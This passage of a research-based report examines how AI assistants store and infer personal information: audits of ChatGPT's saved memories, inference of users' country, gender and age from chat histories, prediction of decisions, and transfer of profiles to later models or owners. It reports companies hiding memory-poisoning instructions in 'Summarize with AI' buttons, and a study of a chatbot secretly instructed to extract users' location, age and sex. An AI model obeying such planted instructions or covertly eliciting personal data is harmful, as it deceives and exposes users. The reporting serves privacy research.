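The 52% of entries counted as psychological are less intimate than that label suggests. Preferences count as desires, so "User prefers concise answers" could qualify. Desires appear in 781 entries (38% of the whole collection), while emotions appear in 153 (about 7%). Because the category is so broad, half the entries can count as psychological in one audit while two-thirds are mundane in another.

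Goals are still valuable information about a person, often more so than moods. Dash and colleagues point out that the entries mostly describe what someone is trying to achieve and how they go about it, which personality psychologists place between passing states and fixed traits. A broad interest category is very useful to an advertiser, but an assistant that helps someone over months needs to know what she wants, and ChatGPT's notes seem to focus on that. The promotion Ana missed in 2023 would probably matter more in such a profile than how she felt that day.

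### Signs of reliance on the assistant

Some entries describe the user's relationship with ChatGPT. For each of the 577 users with at least three memories, Garimella combined the memories and asked a language model whether the user seemed to rely on ChatGPT for decisions that people usually take to a professional or someone they trust.

| Kind of advice | Users with signs of reliance | Share of 577 |
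|---|---|---|
| Financial | 78 | 13.5% |
| Medical | 64 | 11.1% |
| Relationships | 60 | 10.4% |
| Mental health, to a degree the model judged to be dependency | 46 | 8.0% |
| Parenting | 46 | 8.0% |
| Legal | 11 | 1.9% |

These numbers could be too low or too high. Most conversations leave no memory, so the chats almost certainly show more reliance than the notes do. But the model sometimes had only a few short entries to judge from, and dependency is especially hard to diagnose from so little. A record that someone asked about a dose, for example, doesn't show that they took it.

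Relying on ChatGPT isn't necessarily unwise, since it may be better than the available alternative where a doctor is expensive or far away. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that health and wellness was the most common theme in the Indian and Brazilian conversations. But from a note recording this reliance, any later model could learn that the user already gives weight to the assistant's advice, and on which subject. Few other customer records would show this so plainly.

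### People who never agreed to be in the record

A user's profile can contain information about other people, who have no say over it. Garimella found identifying information about real people other than the user in 703 entries, 5.8% of the total. The entries came from the profiles of 205 users, more than one in four. The details included children's names and ages, a spouse's employer, a colleague's opinion of the user, and the behaviour of former partners.

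People in Marta's position usually don't know that such an entry exists, so in practice they can't ask OpenAI to correct or delete it. Even if Marta found out, she would have to show that "User's sister Marta" means her. The GDPR protects anyone who can be identified, whether or not they have an account, but Garimella argues that it doesn't clearly settle how to treat a system that keeps data about people whom its users merely mention.

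The entries also give only the user's side of the story. If Marta uses ChatGPT too, her profile may describe Ana as a sister who keeps bringing up money. Ana couldn't see that entry, and deleting her own account wouldn't remove it.

Details that look harmless individually can identify someone when combined. Garimella gives the example of a user who lives in Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a pregnant wife called Maria. Of the 577 users with at least three memories, the model rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% (13 people) at high risk. The memories of 17 users contained eight or more demographic details.

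A language model made those estimates. Garimella didn't report trying to find anyone, so it isn't clear what a medium risk means in practice. OpenAI doesn't need to work out who Ana is, because she has an account there. The estimates matter if a profile leaks or reaches someone who shouldn't know whose it is. They matter more for Maria, who may have no account of her own and is easy to find through her husband's.

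### How faithfully the entries reflect what people said

Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's memories are mostly faithful. Their headline figure, 84%, is the average share of each entry's words that also appeared in the user's earlier text, not the share of entries that are true. If a user had typed "I don't dislike Marta", an entry saying "dislikes Marta" would overlap completely with that text despite contradicting it.

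The result also depends on how much earlier text the comparison includes. The overlap was 47% with only the message that triggered the entry. It rose to 63% with the user's earlier messages from the same conversation, to 70% with earlier memories from that conversation, and to 84% with memories from past conversations as well. Because ChatGPT wrote those memories, an early mistake would make later repetitions of it look well supported.

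In a second test, which comes closer to measuring accuracy, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from what the user had said, with access to the same material. It rated 77% of entries as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The weakly supported and unsupported entries together come to about three per user.

Some of those are probably correct. In one case, a user asked for a cover letter and ChatGPT saved the user's name, which may have come from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others go well beyond what the user said. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend, and the entry would look the same in either case.

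### How far to trust the labels

Language models did most of the labelling in all three audits. In the study by Dash and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries themselves to check GPT-4o's labels for personal data. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time on average.

That makes the 28% figure rough. If the model was wrong about 26% of all entries and every mistake were in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 2% or as high as 54%. Errors usually go in both directions and partly cancel out, so neither extreme is likely, but a difference of a few points between two audits still means very little.

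The definition of personal data may be part of the problem. In law, it is any information relating to an identifiable person, which on a strict reading covers nearly everything in a named account, including a preference for bullet points. GPT-4o's instructions used a narrower definition that excluded, for example, language preferences.

The model's agreement with the researchers was much higher for the psychological categories, at 93%, but most of those categories are rare, which makes high agreement easy to get. If 7% of entries mentioned an emotion, for example, a labeller who never marked any entry as emotional would still be right 93% of the time.

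Zaman and Hoque checked 200 cases by hand and found that their model, Llama 3.3, was correct in 94% of them. That accuracy may not extend to the memory labels, because their memory results include contradictory figures of 41% and 18%. Garimella gives no agreement rate and calls the analysis a first pass that took a few hours, cost less than $10 in model fees and may contain errors. Individual finds, such as a stored password, are more reliable than the percentages because they are in the file however a classifier labels them. The estimates of reliance and re-identification depend almost entirely on the model's judgement.

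### The newer system and other assistants

All three audits cover the older saved memories. The studies by Dash and colleagues and by Zaman and Hoque found the entries by looking for the tool ChatGPT used to write notes during a chat. That method would probably have missed anything the background process wrote from 2025 onwards. It is also hard to use on the profiles ChatGPT has written since June 2026, because current downloads no longer include memory entries, as far as Zaman and Hoque know.

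An experiment by Dash and colleagues gives a hint of what a system might store if it read everything. They trained or prompted open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then had them write memories for a much larger set of messages. In the original conversations, ChatGPT had saved something after about one message in eleven. Sensitive information appeared in 32% to 35% of the imitating models' entries, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's, and psychological content appeared in 55% to 59%, compared with 52%. Some of that increase comes from the sample, which left out most messages without personal data. The greater number of entries about each person would have a larger effect than these changes in percentage.

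In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five assistants with two invented users instead of donated data. They gave each user 83 personal details, chose unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess, and worked the details into ordinary chats without asking the assistant to remember anything. Then they deleted the chats, left memory on, and looked for the details on the memory page and in the assistant's answers to direct questions.

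| Assistant | Details found by any method | Details on the memory page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% |
| Replika, a companion app | about 59% | 38.6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 39.8% | none |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% |

The first Replika figure follows from the average for all five. ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 67 details that emerged by any method, so someone who checked only that page would have missed about half.

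The assistants also responded to words that weren't addressed to them. When the researchers pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", as a forwarded email might, Copilot's share rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. An email that Ana pastes in for a summary could add to her profile in the same way.

These figures don't show how much an assistant stores about a real user, because the tests used only free accounts and two invented people who were unusually forthcoming, sharing 83 details in about 13 conversations. Some answers may also have come from chats that the provider had not finished deleting, rather than from a profile.

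Jarin and colleagues ran their tests in June and July 2026. OpenAI announced its rebuilt memory in June, so the ChatGPT result could describe the old system, the new one or a mixture. Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary in August, after the tests ended. A new audit of real users would need people to copy out their summary pages by hand or ask the assistant what it knows. The gap in ChatGPT's results suggests that these two methods would produce quite different profiles of the same person.

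## What a model can infer from a long chat history

The audits counted what ChatGPT had saved about people. A model that reads the chats themselves can also produce inferred data, which are conclusions a system draws from the records about things the person never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help with a note to her manager requesting sick leave. She writes that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client some work that evening. A saved memory might record the fever, but a model could also infer that Alice has a recurring illness and feels pressure to work through it.

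A model could make many more inferences like this from Ana's history. Even if she had never mentioned the separation, a model could guess it from her questions about a lease for one person and a budget on one salary. Some kinds of guesses are more reliable than others. In tests so far, models often identified someone's country and gender from a small part of a history. They did much worse with age and income, and an hour-long interview didn't help a model predict what a person would decide in a dilemma.

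### A test on histories without self-descriptions

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The donors came from the same Clickworker pool as two of the memory audits. They also gave their age, gender and country, so the researchers could check a model's guesses against these.

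Companies and researchers often share chat logs after removing names and explicit self-descriptions, assuming the rest is anonymous. To test this, Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3, an open model, label every message, then removed those in which users described themselves. For example, they dropped "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" but kept "How do I pay my loan?" The same model then read the remaining messages in each history, without ChatGPT's replies. It wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and guessed the person's country, gender and age bracket.

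The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed the names of places, people and organisations. If place names stayed in, the results for country are less surprising. Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, which no filter removed.

A provider has no reason to filter Ana's history. A model working from the memory store would see every message in which she gave her age or mentioned her husband, so the experiment probably understates what a model could find out about her. People seldom state such things outright, but they reveal a lot in passing. Before the filtering, Zaman and Garimella counted personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, though this may be an overcount because they had told the model to assume that whatever a user asks about concerns the user. A quarter of those messages were about work or education, and only 1.5% gave an age. The disclosures were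 spread almost evenly over time, with 52% in the first half of an average history.

Zaman and Garimella score the guesses using weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A model that called everyone a man would score misleadingly well on plain accuracy, because two-thirds of the donors were men. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right, with recall, the share of the group's members that the model finds. Of the donors the model called women, 76% were women, but it found only 50% of the women in the study. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. Weighting these by the number of women (360) and men (697) gives an overall score of 0.76.

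| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone (F1) | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Classifier trained on the donors (F1) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 (F1) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3, share of correct guesses | 81% | 76% | 52% |

The trained classifier is XGBoost, a conventional statistical program that learned from other donors' word choices, writing style and topics. Llama was given no such examples and relied on its general knowledge, yet it did far better on country, clearly better on gender and barely better on age. The gender result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing that everyone was a man would have been right 66% of the time. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and in a preliminary check of four open models, larger ones did better with the same text.

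### How much of the history the model needed

The model guessed twenty times for each history, first from the earliest 5% of the messages, then from the earliest 10%, and so on up to the whole history. Zaman and Garimella define the "context needed" as the smallest portion at which the guess is right and stays right at every later step. If the model guesses Ana's gender correctly at 5%, gets it wrong at 10% and is right from 15% onwards, the context needed is 15%.

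The median portion needed was 5% for country and gender, and 70% for age. Five per cent was the smallest portion tested, so even less might have been enough. If Ana wrote at a steady rate, her first 5% would end in the spring of 2023, a year before she asked about her heart, and her first 70% would end in the middle of 2026.

These medians make the model look quicker than it was. The context needed is undefined for anyone the model never got reliably right, so the medians apparently leave those people out. They also count default guesses that happen to be right. A program that called everyone a man would be right about every man at 5% and would never change its answer, so the median for men would be 5% without any inference. The median for women was 20%, which seems to cover only the women the model eventually recognised.

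The share of correct guesses at each step, which includes everyone, gives a better picture.

| Portion of history read | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

The model got a good deal better at inferring a user's country as it read more of the chat history, though most of the gain came in the first quarter. Its inference of gender improved by three points when it read the other 95% of the history. Someone who wanted to hide these two facts by deleting old chats would therefore have to delete nearly everything.

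More text sometimes made the guesses worse. The model placed 94% of the Brazilians correctly after a quarter of the history, but only 81% after all of it. In a smaller group of Indian donors, the model needed an average of 16% of the context to infer age, compared with 54% in the full group. Zaman and Garimella don't explain either result. The 70% median for age is the least secure of the three medians.

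### Whom the model got wrong

The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men (46%, which the paper rounds up to half), but only 56 of the 697 men for women. After reading the full history, it identified 50% of the women correctly and gave no usable answer for the remaining few. Reading more helped little, since the model had already identified 46% of the women correctly after a quarter of the history.

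The model put none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the right age bracket after reading everything they had written. It correctly placed 69% of those aged 18 to 24, 51% of those 25 to 34, and 35% of those 35 to 44, which would be Ana's bracket.

To find out why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the short explanations that the model had written before its guesses. Four stereotypes kept coming up:

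- Questions about programming, Linux, engineering or finance suggested a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggested someone in the United States or Britain.
- Fluent English without local slang or currency suggested an American.
- Modern software and current interests suggested someone young, so the model moved people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling into a younger bracket.

A model's stated reasons aren't always what produced its answer, but here they fit the pattern of errors well. The instructions may have made one error more likely, because the sample answer showing how to format a gender guess was "Male".

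The model correctly placed 75% of Nigerians and only 53% of Pakistanis. Zaman and Garimella report that it classified roughly a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis as American or British, often because of their professional skill. By their own totals, this error was real but less common. The model misplaced about 140 people from these two countries, but it put only 113 donors from all four countries in the United States or Britain. It also wrongly placed about 60 people in India, probably including some of the Pakistanis.

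### What a confidently wrong profile does to a person

Ana's chats are full of building schedules, suppliers and budgets. In a filtered log, the model could easily mistake her for a man. The instructions required an answer and did not allow "unclear", so Ana's label would look as certain as the label for someone whose chats left no doubt.

A wrong label of this kind can affect her without her noticing. If she asks about palpitations, an assistant that has labelled her a young man might leave out causes specific to women. If the provider sells advertising, the label could influence which job, loan or flat adverts she sees. Zaman and Garimella raise this possibility but didn't measure any such effect. The people at risk are mostly those who don't fit the stereotype, such as a woman in engineering or a man of 60 who likes new software.

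The mistake is also harder to correct than an inaccurate saved memory. Ana never typed that she was a man, so she has no message to find and delete. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that data protection law gives people rights over the data a company collects but very little protection against what the company infers.

Monteiro and colleagues asked people how they felt about such conclusions, using a tool they built that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They were more curious than upset overall, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these were wrong or distorted, while others were accurate but the person wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have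 them. Participants generally accepted the provider making and using inferences, but were less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps having them.

These users could see each inference and trace it to its source, which probably made them calmer than if they had discovered the inferences by accident. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, but ordinary users can only ask for that if a page like the tool's shows them the inferences.

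### Chats compared with searches and videos

Companies have profiled people from their web searches for more than twenty years, so chats matter here only if they reveal more than searches do. For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of videos watched. They ran the same test on each source and also had the model guess religion, education, monthly income and vote in India's 2024 general election. They had collected the donors' caste too, but chose not to have the model guess it because that could legitimize automated caste profiling.

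| Weighted F1 | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Chats were best for inferring age, education and voting, and searches were best for the other three. People type the names of prayers and rituals into YouTube, which directly reveals their religion, while in chats it may come up only in passing. Most of the differences are small, and with 212 people, some could be due to chance.

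The gender scores look high partly because 174 of the 212 people were men, and guessing "man" for everyone would have scored 0.74. The model correctly identified 53% of the women from their chats and 61% from their Google searches. It failed to identify the age group of any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any source, so these errors apparently came from the model's assumptions rather than from anything specific to chats.

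Age, income and voting were the hardest to guess. Income is difficult because well-paid people search for directions and homework help like everyone else, and students look up expensive products and business registration out of curiosity. The model chose among four income brackets, and its best score was 0.62. For voting, it chose among the ruling party, the main opposition and another party, and scored 0.52 from chats. Zaman and Garimella report no baseline for this group, so it isn't clear how much better that is than naming the most popular party every time. A campaign that relied on these guesses would often get people's party wrong.

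Ana has connected her email and calendar, and a model would use all of these sources together. Zaman and Garimella tested them only one at a time. Combining them might help a lot with inferring income, since a bank record would show it directly.

### Values in a month of small talk

What someone cares about is harder to check than their age or country, and the usual standard is what the person reports. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with a friendly bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The participants talked about work, friends, games and dinner, and wrote about 159 messages each on average. Day's instructions didn't mention values.

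Participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as security, tradition and self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself). A model then read the chats and predicted how each person would answer. Its predictions matched the participants' answers moderately well overall, but it rated self-direction too high and tradition too low. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of 20 preferred the one based on their own answers to the one based on the model's.

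In another part of the study, the model answered five questions in the participant's place. One was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and the participant had written the other three to ask a possible friend. Participants saw four unlabelled answers to each question and rated them from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". Answers based on the chats averaged between 4.8 and 4.95, depending on the type of question. Answers based on the participant's questionnaire averaged between 4.5 and 4.85, so a month of small talk was about as useful as a direct survey of values. Answers that used no information about the participant averaged about 3.5, and answers written for someone with opposite values scored lowest.

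By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Their ratings are weaker evidence of this than that count suggests, because people can recognise themselves in a vague but agreeable answer. Even answers written without any knowledge of the participants scored near the middle of the scale. The participants also came from the researchers' own networks.

One participant described a limit of any chat history. If she kept telling Day about her job, it would base its impression of her on that, but "my job is just a certain part of my life". Most of Ana's chats are about work too. A model could conclude from them that her career matters more to her than her family, when she may simply not need help with the parts of family life that go well.

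### Personality and decisions after an interview

Knowing someone's values should help a model predict what she would do, and an influential early study supported this idea. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed each participant for two hours, and a language model then used the interview to answer survey questions as that person would. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) summarises the result. The simulations matched participants' answers at a large fraction of the rate at which participants matched their own answers when asked again. They also did better than simulations given only facts such as age and gender.

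Su, Liu and Hu instead tested how well a model could predict people's decisions. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten questions about subjects such as fears, values and relationships, then three to five follow-up questions based on what the person had said. Afterwards each participant answered 25 short dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling. The researchers then had GPT-5 predict those answers from different parts of the interview.

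| What the prediction used | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Ten main answers | 39.5% |
| Main answers and follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The commonest answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview made no detectable difference. The study was small, but its margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. The summary, which most resembles the profile an assistant keeps, was no more useful than the raw answers.

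To find the reason, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the others. In the other 15%, it found that GPT-5 had overlooked or misread useful evidence. In a further check, the auditor saw neither the participants' answers nor GPT-5's predictions, and it found relevant material for about half the dilemmas. But the option this material favoured was the person's choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer was right in 48% of the same cases. Someone who says she values loyalty, for example, may still drop an unreliable friend.

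When GPT-5 misjudged good evidence, it tended to predict that people would keep rules, preserve harmony and meet every obligation. In the case of the friend who keeps cancelling, it predicted that participants would talk to the friend to repair the friendship, but they had chosen to pull back. A model with this tendency might predict that Ana will make up with Marta long before Ana wants to.

Participants' inconsistency may explain part of the difficulty. Five pairs of dilemmas each posed the same trade-off in two forms, and people took the same side in both only 33% of the time. If people's choices depend that much on the wording, no amount of information about a person will produce accurate predictions.

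Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal a person's traits but not the rules the person uses to make decisions. The evidence that they reveal traits is thin. With the follow-up answers, GPT-5 identified people's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality test, in 54% of cases instead of 33%. But it had two guesses per person, and participants who were unsure of their type could name two. On the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists use more often, the match rose only from 60% to 62%. The failure to predict decisions is better supported, and a second model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, did no better than GPT-5.

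### Promises and past decisions

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what people say about themselves, as they do in an interview, with a record of what they had done. The data came from 42 students at a Chinese university who played a game with five AI agents, six rounds with each. In every round, the student and the agent could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. A player could therefore score more by promising to cooperate and then defecting.

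Eight open models predicted the students' choices. Zhang and colleagues scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability of cooperation to a round where the student cooperated than to one where the student defected. Random guessing would score 0.50. The models scored 0.80 with the record of earlier decisions, 0.70 with the dialogue alone, and 0.79 with both, so adding the dialogue to the record gave no detectable improvement.

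In rounds where a student had announced a choice, adding the dialogue barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 73% to 74%. But accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when the student kept the promise, and fell from 65% to 17% when the student broke it. With the dialogue, the models usually predicted that students would do what they had announced, and most students did.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the error by giving the models a list of what each student had announced in earlier rounds and what the student then did. When students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models estimated 69% from the dialogue and the current game's decisions, and 40% with the list.

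People often tell an assistant what they plan to do, but less often report whether they did it. Ana may say three times that she will never lend Marta money again, and a model that reads only her chats has little reason to doubt it, even though her bank record would show another transfer. Connected accounts could therefore do for Ana what the list did for the students, because they record what she did afterwards.

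The game was short and low-stakes, and it repeatedly offered the same two choices. The models were also fairly small and answered without reasoning first. People don't decide thirty times whether to leave a husband, so a model would have no comparable record to learn from.

### Why the results conflict

Park and colleagues succeeded with interviews and Su and colleagues didn't, but they were predicting different things. Survey questions often ask about settled attitudes, which a person may well mention in a two-hour interview. A dilemma makes a person choose between two of their values, and people seldom explain in advance which they would choose.

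The two studies also measured success differently. Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the person's own consistency. Suppose Ana would repeat 80% of her survey answers if asked again a few weeks later, and a simulation matches 60% of them. The simulation scores 75% (60 divided by 80), because it can't fairly be expected to match her answers more often than she does herself. Su and colleagues reported plain accuracy and didn't ask the same questions twice. Correcting for inconsistency would raise their 40%, but it would raise the score of a model given no information about the person by the same proportion, so the interview would still provide no improvement.

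How accurate a simulation seems also depends on what it is compared with. A simulation can beat one built on age and gender and still do no better than always guessing the most common answer, because most people agree on many questions. The later studies that Su and colleagues review are mostly discouraging. In one, simulations built from full personal descriptions were no more accurate than those built from demographics alone.

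Participants in *AI and My Values* recognised themselves in the model's answers, yet GPT-5 couldn't predict people's choices from an interview. These results are compatible because an answer that sounds like a user has to match their tone and general outlook, while a prediction has to identify the one option they would pick. An assistant could therefore seem to know a user very well and still be wrong about what they will do.

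None of these studies gave a model several years of one person's chats and then checked its predictions against that person's later decisions. Unlike an interview, Ana's history records many of her choices as she was making them, which might matter. Su and colleagues recommend asking people what they did in situations like the one to be predicted, and cite newer work in which a person's raw history was more useful than a summary of it. But even a full chat history can mislead about what someone did. Ana's contains several finished messages to her husband, and a model would need access to her email account to see that she never sent them.

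## How a profile passes to a later model, a new owner or a new purpose

Ana's chats stay the same, but in 2028 a model that didn't exist when she wrote them may read them. By then another company may own the database, or the same company may be using it for something she never had in mind, such as choosing advertisements.

### A later model reads the same record

A successor model can use Ana's profile and search her old conversations from its first day, as the previous model did. The provider can also process old chats again. OpenAI designed its 2026 memory system for "multi-year time horizons", and the system draws on many past conversations. The company doesn't state whether it reprocesses a user's whole history after each change of model, though its 2025 background process went back to chats from 2023. By the end of 2026, the model that answered Ana in 2024, the background process of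 2025 and the system that replaced it may all have processed her questions about palpitations.

The successor also receives earlier systems' conclusions. If the 2025 process wrote that Ana "feels hurt that Marta ignores" the loan, a 2028 model may treat this as something Ana said. It could correct the entry by checking the original message, but only if the message still exists and something prompts it to check.

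Some inherited entries may come from outsiders. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies had been hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. If one of these prompts saved an entry in the memory of Ana's assistant, a later model could easily mistake that entry for her own preference.

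Chats can also reach a later model through training, which leaves traces of them in the weights. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word, especially text repeated many times. Most of what Ana typed appears only once, so her chats would mainly add to the model's general knowledge, for example about what people tend to ask in the months before leaving a marriage. The model could apply that knowledge to any user, including those who kept their own chats out of training. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats while they remain temporary.

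### How an old record can become more informative

Suppose a provider wants to know some trait of Ana's, such as the city she lives in. Call the trait X, her stored records H, and the general knowledge available to the model S. The model combines H and S to reach a conclusion, written f(H,S). For any model, however capable:

I(X; f(H,S)) ≤ I(X; H,S)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, averaged over all possible cases. A model's conclusion can carry less information about Ana's trait than the records and the general knowledge carry together, but not more. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

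One model can get more information than another from the same record. Suppose a user is equally likely to live in any of eight cities, each with a local expression used nowhere else. Identifying her city takes 3 bits of information, because three yes-or-no questions are enough. If her chats contain her local expression, a model that can match all eight expressions to their cities gets all 3 bits, while a model that can match none gets no information about her city. A model that can match four identifies her city half the time. The other half of the time, it can only rule out those four cities, which leaves four others and 2 bits of uncertainty. On average 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so this model gains 2 bits.

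A successor can therefore improve in two ways. It may get closer to the bound by making better use of what H and S already contain, such as by connecting two remarks that Ana made a year apart. It may also draw on more outside knowledge, which can raise the bound. If researchers discovered in 2027 that a medicine Ana had mentioned in 2024 can cause palpitations, a 2028 model could draw a conclusion that no model could have drawn in 2024.

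The old profile adds no information of this kind if the chats are still there, because an earlier model wrote it from those same chats. The profile matters more when the chats are gone. If it then says that Ana lent her sister money but leaves out the amount, no later model can learn from it how much she lent.

Here is how the bound applies to some facts about Ana.

| Fact about Ana | What her records contain | Could a later model recover it? |
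|---|---|---|
| She separated from her husband | Questions about a lease and a budget on one salary | Yes, and present models probably could too |
| Her palpitations follow bad weeks at work | Dated messages about both | Quite possibly, if the pattern is real |
| What caused the palpitations | Her symptoms and the normal test results | Only if she also mentioned a useful clue, such as a medicine |
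| Marta thought the loan was a gift | Ana's side of the quarrel, and Marta's email | Not from the chats, but the email states it |
| Marta later repaid her in cash | Nothing | No |

The email shows a limit to this argument, because the bound applies only to a fixed record. H grows when Ana connects her inbox and whenever an assistant asks her a question. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with secret instructions to find out users' location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. In 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than GPT-4 was, but a model talking with Ana can clearly learn more about her than one that only reads her old chats.

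### What happened when different models read the same text

Nobody can calculate the bound for Ana, but researchers can test how much more a stronger model infers from the same text. Staab and colleagues did this with 5,814 comments that 520 people posted on Reddit between 2012 and early 2016. They first read the comments themselves and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes, including location, age, occupation and income, which took about 112 hours. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of and asked nine language models to infer the same attributes.

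| Model | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51% |
| Llama-2 70B | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 85.5% |

The number in each Llama model's name is its size in billions of weights, so the second model is ten times as large as the first. The larger model found considerably more in the same comments, and GPT-4 found more still. People wrote those comments at least seven years before GPT-4's release, when no program could have profiled them this way. These commenters are the closest real parallel to someone whose 2024 chats a 2028 model reads.

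Some of the difference came from general knowledge. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne because the manoeuvre is particularly common there. The researchers also graded each label by difficulty. Grade-four labels often required a web search, for example to look up a local drink, while grade-three labels took more reasoning. GPT-4, which had no search engine, did slightly better on grade four than on grade three. Fewer than 70 labels were in grade four, so the gap may be partly chance.

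The researchers used a commercial tool to delete places, names, dates and similar details from the comments, but GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to about 55%. The model could still use dialect and context that the tool had missed.

The 85.5% figure overstates how much a model could find out about a randomly chosen person, because it covers only attributes that the researchers could infer from the comments with some confidence. It also measures agreement with the researchers' labels, which the Reddit users never confirmed, so a model would have scored lower for noticing something the researchers had missed.

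The 2026 studies of chats and interviews include a few such comparisons, though they had other aims. In Zaman and Garimella's test on ChatGPT histories, Llama 3.3 was far better than the conventional classifier at inferring a user's country but barely better at inferring age. Its general knowledge helped a great deal when the text contained clues about a place, but very little with age when it had only a stereotype about young people and software to use.

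The result for predicting decisions was less impressive. Su and colleagues tried a second model with the same interviews, and it did no better than GPT-5. If their review of GPT-5's mistakes was right, a stronger model could correct at most the 15% of those mistakes where the interview contained useful evidence. The reviewer could also have missed evidence, so the real limit may be somewhat higher.

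A successor would therefore probably learn more from Ana's old chats about her circumstances, but only a little more about what she will decide. The most direct test would be to give successive models from one company the same person's history over several years, and none of these experiments did that.

Cost also affects how much anyone learns from an old record. Staab and colleagues estimated that models were about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human readers. A company could always have paid someone to read Ana's chats and write a report on her, but it would never have done so for a billion users.

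### When the records get a new owner

Ana can export her history to another company, but a merger or sale can transfer it without her doing anything. CNN (2026) reported in February that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was merging with the rocket company SpaceX. In such a merger, the database can stay on the same servers while control over it changes. Elon Musk already ran both companies, so the change may have had little practical effect on Grok's users, but a sale to an unrelated owner could affect them much more.

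The best-known precedent for selling intimate records is the sale of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company. When it filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2025, it had genetic data from about 15 million people. Its privacy terms allowed it to transfer personal information in a sale or bankruptcy. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, outbid it with $305 million. More than two dozen US states went to court, arguing that the company needed customers' explicit consent to sell their genetic data. A judge approved the sale in June 2025.

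The outcome was better than many customers had feared, because the buyer promised to honour the existing privacy policy and let people delete their data. But this depended on who won the bidding, and customers who had sent in saliva to learn about their ancestry had no vote on that.

DNA also shows how a record can gain value without changing. A DNA test result from 2012 contains the same genetic variants today, but researchers have since linked many more of them to diseases. In the terms used above, H stayed fixed while S grew.

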